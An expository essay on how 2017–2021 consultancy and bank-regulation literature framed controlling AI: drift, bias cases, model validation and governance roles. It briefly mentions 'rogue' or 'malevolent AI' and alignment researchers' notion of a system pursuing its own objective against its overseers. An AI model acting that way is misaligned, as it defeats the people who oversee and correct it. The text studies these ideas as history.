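# How the enterprise responsible-AI literature of 2017-2021 framed keeping AI under control

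## What was the enterprise responsible-AI literature, and who wrote it?

The enterprise responsible-AI literature consists of books, consultancy reports, company guides and practitioner manuals that advised organisations, between 2017 and 2021, on managing the risks of their artificial intelligence. Accountants, management consultants, technology companies and a few academics wrote it. They wrote for the heads of business units, risk managers, internal auditors and data scientists who had to answer for what an algorithm did in a bank, an insurer or a city administration. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, were not yet in wide business use, so the systems they had in mind were narrower than what "AI" now suggests.

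These texts often use the word "control", mostly as risk managers do, to mean a procedure, check or limit that makes a named risk less likely or less harmful and that an auditor can test. If a bank requires a second officer to review every loan its software refuses, an auditor can pull a hundred refusals from the files and see whether a second officer signed each one. A promise to treat applicants fairly is not a control in this sense, because an auditor cannot test it. The word could also mean mastery of a powerful force. *Controlling AI*, by Sokalski, Klous and Chandrasekaran (2019), three specialists at the accounting firm KPMG, began with steam power and flight as forces that people had learned to master. Its closing pages offered "testing of controls", an ordinary audit term.

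### What "AI" meant in a company

In most companies of the period, AI meant a predictive model trained on past data to output a score, class or forecast, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. Each model typically served one decision. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from 2019, includes examples such as detecting fraud and vetting résumés and loan applications, all work that employees used to do. Models sometimes replaced these employees and sometimes advised them. Sokalski and colleagues open with a scene in which a bank's directors want to know why applicants of a certain age or race are not getting loans. The algorithm may have refused the applicants itself or only informed the loan officers who did.

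Sokalski and colleagues mention a model trained on a million past loan applications, each with 100 attributes. An example with invented sums of money can show how such a model gets from data to a decision.

The bank starts with a table. Each row is an old application, and the columns hold the applicant's income, debts, missed payments, the length of the loan and so on. One further column records what happened: the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training means finding a formula that turns the attributes into a good estimate of the outcome. In logistic regression, one of the oldest methods, the formula is

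p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀))

where the x's are the applicant's attributes, the b's are weights and p is the estimated chance of default. The computer picks the weights that make the million known outcomes most probable. Newer methods such as neural networks replace the weighted sum with something far harder to read, but the procedure around it stays much the same.

The model then scores a new applicant by estimating the probability of default, p, and the bank chooses a cut-off to turn that score into a decision. If a repaid loan earns 600 dollars and a defaulted one loses 5,400, the expected gain is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, or 600 − 6,000p, so the bank comes out ahead whenever p is below 10%. An applicant who scores 4% is worth 360 dollars on average and gets the loan. One who scores 15% would lose the bank 300 dollars on average and is refused or sent to a loan officer.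 The rule that excluded the second applicant came from the data and nobody at the bank wrote it, which is why the directors in KPMG's scene could find no one to explain it.

A model like this can become less accurate after deployment, even if nobody alters it, because the data or what the data predict have changed. This is called drift. In *Controlling machine-learning algorithms and their biases*, two McKinsey consultants, Baer and Kamalnath (2017), described a case that fits the loan model. Risky borrowers tend to prefer longer loans, so the model learns to treat long loans as riskier. Salespeople notice and advise their weaker customers to ask for the shortest loan. The shorter loan improves the customer's score but sharply raises the monthly instalment, and many of these customers default. In the invented figures, the applicant with a 15% predicted chance of default might now score 8%,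 on which the bank expects to gain 120 dollars. If the true chance has risen to 20%, the bank should expect to lose 600 dollars.

Here the mix of applications has changed, and so has the meaning of a short loan. The bank can catch the change in the mix early by checking the distribution of loan lengths each month, as Baer and Kamalnath suggested, though they warned that a new promotion or a turn in the economy could produce the same shift. It can detect the change in meaning only once loans start to fail. Drift can also happen without anyone gaming the system, as in another of their examples, where a customer has a spotless mortgage record but has long depended on a tax benefit that is about to expire to make the payments.

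### The authors and their readers

Accountants and consultants shaped this literature, and they wrote for people who controlled budgets. In an early McKinsey article, published in November 2017, Baer and Kamalnath briefly explained to executives how models pick up bias and when a simpler method would serve better. KPMG's British arm wrote *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) for internal auditors, who check a company's own procedures, and for risk managers and heads of IT. The paper grew out of workshops in London during 2017, where KPMG staff met internal auditors from five large British companies. They decided that no existing framework was detailed enough to use and began to draft one.

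Accenture built a "fairness tool" that checked both the training data and the model for signs that some group was being treated unfairly. People without much coding experience could use it, Axios reported in *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* (2018). Rumman Chowdhury, who led the work, was the first person to hold the responsible-AI post at Accenture. In *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, an interview with New, Chowdhury recalled that nobody knew what the job would involve when Accenture filled it.

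The other large firms followed within about two years. *Frameworks Seek to Control AI* (BigDATAwire, 2019) reported that KPMG launched its AI in Control framework in February 2019, and that the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had already published a scheme ranking AI projects by the harm they might do, from annoyance to physical injury. PwC released a toolkit in July 2019. Deloitte (2020) announced a Trustworthy AI framework in August 2020, and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published six steps that year for turning principles into practice, drawn from its work with clients.

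KPMG's framework had four headings, PwC's had five and Deloitte's had six. All three included fairness, explainability and security, and a company that adopted one framework lost little by ignoring the others. Each framework gave executives questions to ask their technical staff, in words a board would recognise, such as who was accountable for a model and how anyone would know if it failed.

Technology companies, by contrast, wrote as makers of the systems. Microsoft published a book, *The Future Computed*, in January 2018. Smith and Shum wrote the foreword and their teams wrote the rest. The book set out six ethical principles and also discussed jobs and regulation at length. Google issued its AI principles that June. A year later, Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) called them a charter and described the processes, teams and training the company was building around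 them. Google also published a design handbook, the People + AI Guidebook, to which 40 of its product teams contributed, according to its *Responsible AI*.

In September 2018, IBM released products meant to help companies reduce bias in their AI (Vanian, 2018, *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*). Alongside them it released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that, according to IT-Online, went further than earlier open-source resources by correcting bias in models as well as checking the training data for it. Technology companies thus contributed their own rules of conduct and sometimes code.

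The books are more varied in their aims than their titles suggest. Daugherty and Wilson's *Human + Machine* (Harvard Business Review Press, March 2018) is mainly about profit. It draws on research with 1,500 organisations to advise managers on redesigning their processes around AI, partly by creating new human jobs, some of them supervisory. Dignum, an academic and a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, November 2019), a 127-page overview that connects the philosophy of ethics with the design of algorithms. Its publisher recommended it to undergraduates as well as practitioners. Tobias Baer, who co-wrote the McKinsey article, expanded its theme to book length in *Understand, Manage, and Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (Apress, June 2019), which offers managerial techniques against bias for business users and statistical ones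 for data scientists.

Manuals for the people who build models came last. Hall, Gill and Cox (2020) organized their 67-page book *Responsible Machine Learning*, which O'Reilly published that October, under the headings of people, processes and technology. They expected readers to know what a model was and to want a list of practical steps.

### Why it appeared when it did

The literature followed public scandals over biased algorithms. In 2016 ProPublica investigated an algorithm that many American courts consulted in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk twice as often as white ones. Insurance Journal (2018) recounted the case in its report on Accenture's tool, and quoted Chowdhury on clients who felt ill-equipped to think about the social effects of their algorithms and wanted "checks and balances". PwC's guide cited the same investigation, along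 with an October 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool biased against women. A 2020 BCG publication opened with a list of such failures, including credit cards with lower limits for women than for men of similar means.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, began to apply in May 2018 and exposed companies to very large fines. It covers far more than AI, but sellers of AI services immediately used it as a selling point. *Accenture Technology launches AI testing services* (2018), a trade-press report, linked Accenture's new offering to the rush to comply. *IBM launches real-time algorithmic bias detection tools*, in Biometric Update, reported that IBM told customers its new records of a model's accuracy, fairness and lineage might help with GDPR compliance.

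Meanwhile, companies, governments and institutes were publishing statements of AI principles. Google published its own after an outcry over its work with governments. PwC counted more than 70 such documents in 2019, and a year later BCG found more than 80 sets of principles, nearly all without guidance on how to carry them out. This gave consultants an opening, because companies that had publicly promised fair AI now needed someone to tell their staff how to deliver it, and "principles into practice" became a stock phrase in this literature.

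The last factor was hesitation inside the companies. In KPMG's 2019 survey of American chief executives, 23% were piloting AI, 47% had begun limited use in specific processes and 31% said they had fully implemented it for some. A few lines above those figures, Sokalski and colleagues wrote that for most organisations AI was "still in the lab". Both can be true only if "fully implemented" meant something modest. Legal worries were spreading as well. *Trust at the center* (Ammanath 2019), written for Deloitte, cited a Wall Street Journal finding that twice as many companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2018 as in the previous year's.

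### The commercial interest

Many of these authors were selling what they recommended. *Controlling AI* ends by listing the "key differentiators" of KPMG's AI in Control framework and naming two KPMG advisers to contact. PwC's guide closes with the words "PwC can help". Most of its figures on how unready companies were come from a survey of about 250 executives, whose responses were collected through a free online diagnostic that PwC offered to prospective clients. Deloitte later announced that it had turned its framework into a monitoring product with the software company Chatterbox Labs. Even Baer and Kamalnath, whose article mostly teaches statistics, suggested that a company with no insight into its own problem might do well to "bring in a consultant".

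The manuals and books had similar ties. Cox, Gill and Hall, who wrote *Responsible Machine Learning*, all had roles at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software and offered the report on its website. *Actionable Strategies for Mitigating Risk & Driving Adoption with Responsible ML*, their online talk based on the report, gave Cox's title as director of product marketing. Daugherty and Wilson were Accenture executives, though they gave their royalties to retraining programmes. *Understand, Manage, and Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (Apress, 2019) describes Baer as a former McKinsey partner. Dignum had the least obvious product to sell of the writers named here.

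Accounting firms must stay independent of the companies they audit, so KPMG warned in small print that some of the services it described might not be available to its audit clients. Deloitte included a similar notice.

This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong. Chowdhury told Axios that nobody could fix fairness by pushing a button, and that Accenture's tool worked best on certain kinds of model. KPMG developed its framework with Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who also headed an algorithm-auditing firm and whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had attacked the kind of algorithm that KPMG's clients were running. But the interest does affect how much weight to give the literature's central argument, that lack of trust was holding AI back.

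Sokalski and colleagues described a "trust gap" in which executives hesitate to hand decisions to machines they cannot explain, so the benefits stay out of reach until the machines become explainable. PwC had estimated that AI would add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and in *Leaders need to take responsibility for — and action on — responsible AI practices* (2019) it said that the gain would arrive only if organisations adopted responsible practices throughout. BCG listed customer loyalty, easier recruitment and higher margins as further benefits of responsible AI.

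The literature's claims are stronger than its evidence. The best evidence is Deloitte's survey of companies already using AI, in which 56% of respondents agreed that their organisation was slowing adoption because of emerging risks. The question was the right one, although it is easy to agree with a statement in a survey. Other figures give weaker support to the conclusions drawn from them. KPMG reported that 66% of chief executives had overlooked computer-driven analysis because it contradicted their experience or intuition, and presented this as evidence of demand for explainable AI. It could equally show that executives trust their intuition, and a better explanation might not change their minds. BCG's most striking figure, that companies lost a third of their revenue from affected customers in the year after an incident, concerned the misuse of data rather than faulty models.

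In their fifth chapter, *Driving Value with Responsible Machine Learning Innovation*, Hall, Gill and Cox began with a press claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production, then turned to trust and risk. But projects fail for many reasons, and *Controlling AI* itself names data quality as the number one challenge for adopters. None of these texts compares companies that put controls in place with similar companies that did not, to see which went on to use more AI. Without such a comparison, the trust gap is a plausible explanation for some of the hesitation, and the people who proposed it stood to gain if boards believed it.

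### The end of the period, and the neighbouring texts

The literature ends with books published in 2022 and 2023. Ammanath's *Trustworthy AI* (Wiley, March 2022) is close in spirit to the earlier work and gives most of the headings in Deloitte's framework their own chapters. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, 2023) is 466 pages long, compared with 67 for the earlier *Responsible Machine Learning*, which Patrick Hall co-wrote. *Responsible AI in the Enterprise* (Packt, July 2023) has a section on bias in large language models and a chapter on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies adapt to many tasks. It also covers PwC's toolkit in the same part of the book as the international standards bodies, so within four years a consultancy's sales material had become study material for practitioners.

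Technical alignment researchers were also working on keeping AI under control in the same years. They studied how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than their overseers. They worked mainly in AI laboratories, universities and non-profit institutes, and wrote largely for other researchers. The business authors knew of these worries. KPMG's auditors mentioned Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the danger of machines that surpass human intelligence, said they did not mean to dismiss the concern, and turned to the practical risks of the systems their companies were installing.

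Official texts came later, and they bind a company in different ways. A voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF, January 2023), is organised advice. A company may adopt all, some or none of it, and cannot pass or fail. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Companies choose whether to take part, and an outside auditor can check those that do against each requirement and grant or refuse a certificate. A law applies without the company's consent, and a public authority can punish a breach. The GDPR was the law that most concerned these authors. The AI Act, which deals with AI directly, was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and entered into force in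 August 2024. Deloitte listed the proposal among the initiatives its clients should know about.

The distinctions between them can be unclear in practice. For example, if a large customer requires certification in its contracts, a supplier has little choice about following a formally voluntary standard.

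## What did it think could go wrong with AI?

Two texts from the first half of 2019 show most clearly what these authors feared. In April, three senior partners at McKinsey (Cheatham, Javanmardian and Samandari) published *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, which catalogues risks and suggests controls for them. KPMG published *Controlling AI* in June.

### KPMG and the decision nobody could explain

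In *Controlling AI*, Sokalski and colleagues call control the "common element" of all world-changing technologies, and argue that companies will get the full benefit of AI only once they understand and control how it works. In their boardroom scene, a bank's model may be discriminating, and neither the head of consumer lending nor the chief digital officer can account for its decisions. The paper is mostly about this inability to account for what a model decides.

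Sokalski and colleagues contrasted the bank's model with older business software, which follows rules that people wrote. An insurer's decision table always returns the same premium for the same kind of customer, and anyone who doubts the premium can look up the rule. They estimated that companies already knew over 80% of the practices needed to keep such systems accurate, and called supervising them "relatively easy". A learning system, by contrast, may pick up patterns that nobody was looking for, and it gives its answers with a degree of confidence rather than certainty.

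The literature's contrast between deterministic older systems and probabilistic newer ones is a little too neat, because an ordinary loan model is also deterministic. If a bank enters the same applicant twice, it gets the same 15% chance of default both times. The model is harder to supervise than the older systems because nobody wrote its rules.

Change over time adds to the difficulty. Sokalski and colleagues often have in mind algorithms that keep learning in use, so a model could pass every test in January and be biased by June because of what its users had taught it. They also warn that models can drift if left untrained for long periods. Retraining a model and leaving it alone therefore both carry risk, and a company has to keep monitoring it.

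Their remedy is to check each model against four "trust anchors": integrity, explainability, fairness and resilience. In the integrity check, which they compare to a home inspection, an inspector traces where the training data came from, looks at who controlled the training, and confirms that no later change has compromised the algorithm's original goal. Explainability means that people can find out why a model made a particular prediction, which matters most when someone has to act on it. They point to LIME, which explains one decision at a time. For a refused applicant, it might show that missed payments counted most.

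For fairness, a company should use only attributes that are relevant and permitted, and check for proxies. A postal code can stand in for ethnicity or income, so deleting the column for race may achieve little. The company should not remove every sensitive attribute, though, because sex or race can matter in medical treatment. Resilience is mainly about security, which means limiting who can access the model, watching for anomalies, and protecting the data it will learn from next. PwC gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car reads it as a 30 mph limit.

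KPMG's example of the framework in use was much more modest. The city of Amsterdam had an algorithm that sorted residents' online reports of problems such as rubbish in the street, deciding how urgent each was and which department should respond. If the algorithm had learned to rank some neighbourhoods' complaints lower, a fairness check could reveal that, and the city could fix it without much trouble.

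### McKinsey's catalogue

Cheatham and colleagues were writing against complacency. They described executives who believed they had no AI that could "blow up", or who left the whole matter to their technical staff. Their article traces AI risks to five sources, and the first three concern what a model depends on:

- **Data.** A hospital removes a patient's name from one part of a medical record and leaves it in the doctor's notes.
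- **Technology.** A financial institution's compliance software missed trading problems because its data feeds no longer included every customer's trades.
- **Security.** Fraudsters piece together harmless-looking marketing, health and financial data to create false identities.
- **Misbehaving models.** A model gives biased or unstable results, or refuses people loans without any indication of what they could do about it.
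- **Interaction between people and machines.** An operator fails to overrule a system that is wrong, or overrules one that is right.

Some of the literature's best observations are about how these problems arise unnoticed. Vendors add models to software that a company already uses, so the company may be using AI without knowing it. A sales team that sells better to some groups than to others can unintentionally train a sales tool to leave the others out.

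The article then lists fifteen risks across five stages of a system's life, with sample controls for each stage. McKinsey's interactive version, *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, adds a worked example for each risk. The table below gives one from each stage.

| Stage | Risk | Example | Sample control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Unethical use | A marketing model manipulates public opinion through social media | Independent review of the model's purpose |
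| Data management | Inaccurate data | A diagnostic tool relies on mislabelled medical scans | Minimum standards for data quality |
| Model development | Unrepresentative data | A recruiting model learns only from one university's applicants | Guidelines for choosing training data |
| Implementation | Implementation errors | Wrong measurement units lead to wrong doses in a clinical trial | A controlled pilot before launch |
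| Use | Slow response to problems | A bank keeps a fraud model after criminals have changed their methods | More frequent monitoring of higher-risk models |

An auditor can test most of these controls, which makes the table more useful than another set of principles. Much of it would apply to any software, as the example of wrong measurement units shows, and Cheatham and colleagues acknowledged that the same risks and remedies applied to all advanced analytics. The evidence is weak, because none of the fifteen risks has an estimate of how likely or serious it is. Two unnamed banks illustrate the controls, but neither example includes a measurement of harm avoided.

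The paper covered only harm that comes directly from building AI, misapplying it or mishandling its data. It left out job losses, which it called important, and "second-order effects" such as the decay of doctors' diagnostic skills.

Leaving out the decay of skills is a weakness because some of the controls depend on those skills. One of the fifteen risks is that physicians follow a diagnostic tool without questioning it, and the suggested control is to train them to recognize when to override it. That training will not help much if they can no longer make the diagnosis themselves.

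General intelligence appears only once, as a "holy grail" that might or might not be achievable, in a passage about AI's potential rather than its risks. The risks do include very large harms, such as deaths from a faulty medical algorithm and threats to national security, but in the examples given, the algorithm makes a mistake or an adversary feeds it false information.

### What "losing control" meant

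KPMG and McKinsey both thought of an AI system as having one intended purpose, which its owners decide before anyone builds it. In their view, harm comes from error, bias, misuse or attack, and managers have lost control when they can't explain a decision or can't correct it.

Sokalski and colleagues used alarming language when they wrote of AI "getting it wrong or going rogue", but they then set out what people would need to know: the model's intended purpose, who trained it, where the data came from and how the company protected it. Such records would help a bank investigate a faulty credit model, but would be little help against a system that was working against its owners.

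A web page for PwC's responsible-AI services lists "Inability to control malevolent AI" as a risk, along with job losses and autonomous weapons, so not all of the literature drew McKinsey's boundary. But PwC's answer to malevolent AI is company-wide oversight with clearly identified risks and controls, "Similar to any other technology". Another version of the list, in PwC's *AI you can trust*, has "detecting rogue AI and unintended consequences" instead of malevolent AI, next to a lack of human agency and unclear accountability, which are more familiar problems for a risk manager.

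PwC's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019), written for Indian companies, has a section headed "Controlling AI". Its first example is of misuse, a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and stole more than 200,000 euros. PwC attributes a system's sudden departure from its purpose to manipulation or compromise by people or other AI systems. It also asked executives how confident they were that they could "detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system", and 65% worldwide were not confident. PwC discussed this result only as a problem of detecting the malfunction, not of shutting the system down.

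Technical alignment researchers used "loss of control" to mean a system pursuing its own objective against its overseers' wishes. These business texts used the term differently and did not describe how a system might come to do that.

### Four failures of the period

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a good example of what could go wrong. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, a team began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon edited the programs to ignore particular terms, but this did not guarantee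 that they would not discriminate in other ways. It eventually disbanded the team. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

McKinsey's example of a recruiting model trained on one university's applicants is nearly the same mistake as Amazon's, and KPMG's warning about proxies applies to the verbs. But Amazon's staff could explain much of what had gone wrong and still couldn't reliably correct it, so explainability alone would not have saved the project.

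A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 matches McKinsey's fifth source of risk just as closely. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At 45 mph, that is about 110 metres. The system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it without emergency braking to prevent or soften a collision, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to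 a machine that usually works.

Something close to KPMG's boardroom scene happened a few months after *Controlling AI* appeared. In November 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, could give the regulator the reasons for its decision on every person who had complained.

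The explanation existed, but the customers hadn't received it. The law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit, and the bank made cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their limits. PwC had anticipated this problem better than KPMG did in its scene, by advising companies to tailor explanations to customers as well as to regulators and data scientists. The lending was found to be lawful, but that doesn't settle whether it was fair in a wider sense. The New York State Department of Financial Services pointed out that income and credit history can themselves reflect past discrimination.

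The hardest case for this literature is a health algorithm that did what its makers built it to do. American health systems used it to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs and medical records. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the coming year without using race, and its makers treated cost as a measure of need.

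Let R be a patient's risk score, C the cost in the following year and H the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score and found, on average,

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

The first line means that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost 5,147 dollars and white patients 4,995. The second line means that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry to the programme, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for white patients. The hospital spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate forecast of cost understated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness, the Black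 share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

KPMG told companies to look for proxies among a model's inputs, but here the proxy was what the model predicted. The algorithm would have passed a check that it still met its original goal, because that goal was to predict cost. A reviewer checking for fairness could also have missed the problem by comparing costs. A reviewer doing McKinsey's independent review of a model's purpose might have caught it by asking whether cost was a good measure of need.

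Cathy O'Neil, who helped KPMG develop its framework, came closest to the right question. In a quotation that Sokalski and colleagues printed beside the framework, she wanted a final check that a system had achieved its overall goal without "overly negative consequences for any particular stakeholder". With that check, a company would examine what happens to people without assuming that it had chosen the right target.

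Human review helped only a little. Doctors saw the scores alongside other information and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

### Why the picture suited its time

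The best argument for this picture of risk is that a predictive model could act only through the decisions a company attached to its scores. Wrong scores could still harm thousands of people, but the company could withdraw the model. Amazon, for example, gave up on its hiring tool and kept a much weaker version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. Controlling systems like these mostly meant finding bad decisions early and correcting them. If a bank had focused on machines resisting shutdown, it would have had less attention left for the applicants it was wrongly refusing.

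In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started with a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed and caused the reported harm. Some systems were badly designed, some were untested, and some stopped working when conditions changed. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. The researchers called fears of humans losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature" because the industry was still struggling to make its products work at all.

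This collection of past breakdowns is good evidence of what was going wrong at the time, but weaker evidence of what could go wrong later, because it can't include kinds of systems that nobody had built. The researchers also chose cases in which the technology failed, so their sample doesn't show how often people misused systems that worked. The health algorithm complicates their argument that worries about badly chosen objectives presuppose very capable AI, because it was an ordinary commercial product that went wrong because of its objective.

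Raji and colleagues also identified failures that KPMG and McKinsey had largely missed. Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face, and some vendors make false claims. ScaleFactor, a start-up, advertised software that could do a small business's accounts, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. McKinsey's fifteen risks did not include a company buying AI that had never worked, though its controls included a proof-of-concept test that might expose such a product.

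Both firms tended to assume that a model was useful and then ask whether it was also fair, secure and explainable. Raji and colleagues found the same assumption in audits of hiring tools, which checked whether the software selected protected groups at 80% or more of the usual rate but rarely whether it could identify good candidates. Amazon's tool also failed to identify good candidates. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people, and by the end its results were almost random.

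## Who was supposed to be in charge inside the company?

Banks had to decide who is responsible for a model long before consultants wrote about responsible AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance, usually called SR 11-7, which remained in effect until April 2026. It set the pattern for model risk management, the practice of listing, independently validating and monitoring every model a bank relies on.

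### What bank supervisors asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, so both a traditional credit score and a neural network qualified. The regulators thought a model could do damage if it contained errors, and that even a sound model could do damage if people used it for something it didn't suit. They also wanted developers to identify and justify any proxy in their data. If the makers of the hospital algorithm had worked under this guidance, they would have had to defend in writing their use of cost as a proxy for need.

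The regulators mainly demanded "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus grows with the volume of lending has a reason to pass the lending model, so the regulators wanted reviewers to be separate from developers and paid for the quality of their reviews. Reviewers also needed enough technical skill to find flaws and enough standing to get them fixed. As evidence of influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a review. An auditor can check such cases more easily than most statements about corporate culture.

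The regulators did not trust a model's users to be its main critics, because people rarely object to a result that favours them. The salespeople in Baer and Kamalnath's example, who steered weak borrowers towards short loans, had no reason to complain about the scores.

Independent validation was the main form of challenge. People who had neither built nor used the model, and who had no stake in the outcome, were to examine it before its first use and keep checking it afterwards. The bank also needed an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry would list the model's purpose, inputs, limits on use, developers and validators, and how long it should remain valid. Because some models feed others, one party had to keep a list for the whole firm.

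All this was meant to protect the bank. The regulators wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole", and the damage they listed was financial loss, poor decisions and harm to reputation. They used the word "discriminatory" only in its statistical sense, for a model's ability to tell good risks from bad. Other laws dealt with discrimination in lending. Responsible-AI writers wanted similar controls to protect the applicant too, but a validator who has only tested accuracy may not know how to do that.

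### The three lines

SR 11-7 divided the work among model owners, risk-control staff and internal auditors. Auditors in every industry call a very similar division the three lines. The first line runs the system and manages its risks day to day, the second oversees those risks, and the third audits both. For a loan model, the three lines would be the lending department, the risk department and internal audit.

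Under SR 11-7, internal audit checks that validations happened on time, that the model inventory is complete and that the validators had the standing to report bad news. It does not validate the model again. An auditor who has helped validate models should not assess the whole framework, because they would be reviewing their own work.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, promoted the three lines in a 2013 position paper and revised the model in 2020 to let the first two lines work more closely together. In 2017 and 2018 it also published a framework for auditing a company's AI strategy, its governance and the "human factor". The things to examine included data quality, ethics and the "black box". In September 2021 COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies that includes the IIA, published a paper by Deloitte staff. They applied COSO's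 existing enterprise risk framework to AI, from governance and strategy through to reporting.

Both bodies gave risk managers and auditors new things to review but didn't change how the work was divided between them. This appealed to companies that already had a risk department and an audit plan, because they could start without creating a new profession. But banks were also under outside pressure to maintain the structure, because an examiner could ask to see the inventory. A retailer that copied the structure had no such examiner and had to enforce it internally.

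### One model, from charter to retirement

Cheatham and colleagues described a European bank that extended its existing risk framework to the AI it wanted to use in call centres, mortgage decisions, customer relationships and treasury management. Its chief operating officer gathered leaders from business, IT, security and risk management to rank the risks. Poor or biased product recommendations ranked unexpectedly high. The bank's oversight committee then compared the framework with what AI would require and marked the parts to deepen, redefine or extend.

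Together, the duties that McKinsey's article and SR 11-7 assign give roughly the following path for the invented loan model, though neither document names a signatory for every step in a model's life.

The head of consumer lending, as model owner, signs a use-case charter. It states what the score is for, which decisions it may influence, and where a loan officer must approve the outcome. The European bank wrote similar principles for decisions affecting a customer's financial health. Its staff were supposed to catch circumstances the model could not account for, such as a death in the family.

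The charter also states a risk tier, which determines how much checking the model gets. SR 11-7 tied the rigour of validation to a model's complexity and effect on the business, so a model that decides a million loan applications belongs in the top tier, unlike one that forecasts demand for stationery. The owner can propose the tier, but the risk department should confirm it, because a lower tier means less work for the owner.

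The data scientists sign the development log. At the European bank, software required them to record the code, training data and chosen parameters throughout development. SR 11-7 set a useful standard for such documentation: someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand how it works, what it assumes and where its limits are. A log like that would at least have given the directors in KPMG's boardroom scene a record to consult.

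An independent validator then signs a report on the model's weaknesses. If the weaknesses are serious, the bank should forbid the model or allow it only under tight limits until someone fixes them. If they cannot be fixed within the model's design, the bank should reject the model.

Model owners had to ensure their models had gone through "appropriate validation and approval processes", but each bank could decide who gave the approval. The risk department, or a committee that includes it, is the natural choice, because SR 11-7 gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff could also let a model run before validation was complete, provided there was a deadline for finishing it and a limit on the model's use. That exception is most tempting when a launch is urgent, so an auditor would do well to count how often a bank grants it.

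Once the model is running, the owner signs off on the monitoring reports and the risk department reviews them. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and a record of overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed the model's output. If loan officers often overrule the score and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding. The European bank also required everyone with a stake in a model, including the sponsoring executive, to prepare a fallback plan in case the model's performance drifted, its data shifted or a natural disaster changed the conditions it was trained on.

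Those plans went to the board's risk committee. In this scheme, directors or their delegates approve the policy each year but do not sign off on individual models. Senior managers report to them on the most significant models and on the combined risk of all models. The combined risk matters because ten models that rely on the same faulty data can fail together.

Model retirement gets the least attention. SR 11-7 included recently retired models in the inventory but did not name who should order a retirement. In practice, the owner can withdraw the model, or control staff can restrict it until it is no longer worth running. An owner whose sales targets depend on the model will rarely withdraw it before control staff restrict it.

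### The bank that banned opaque models

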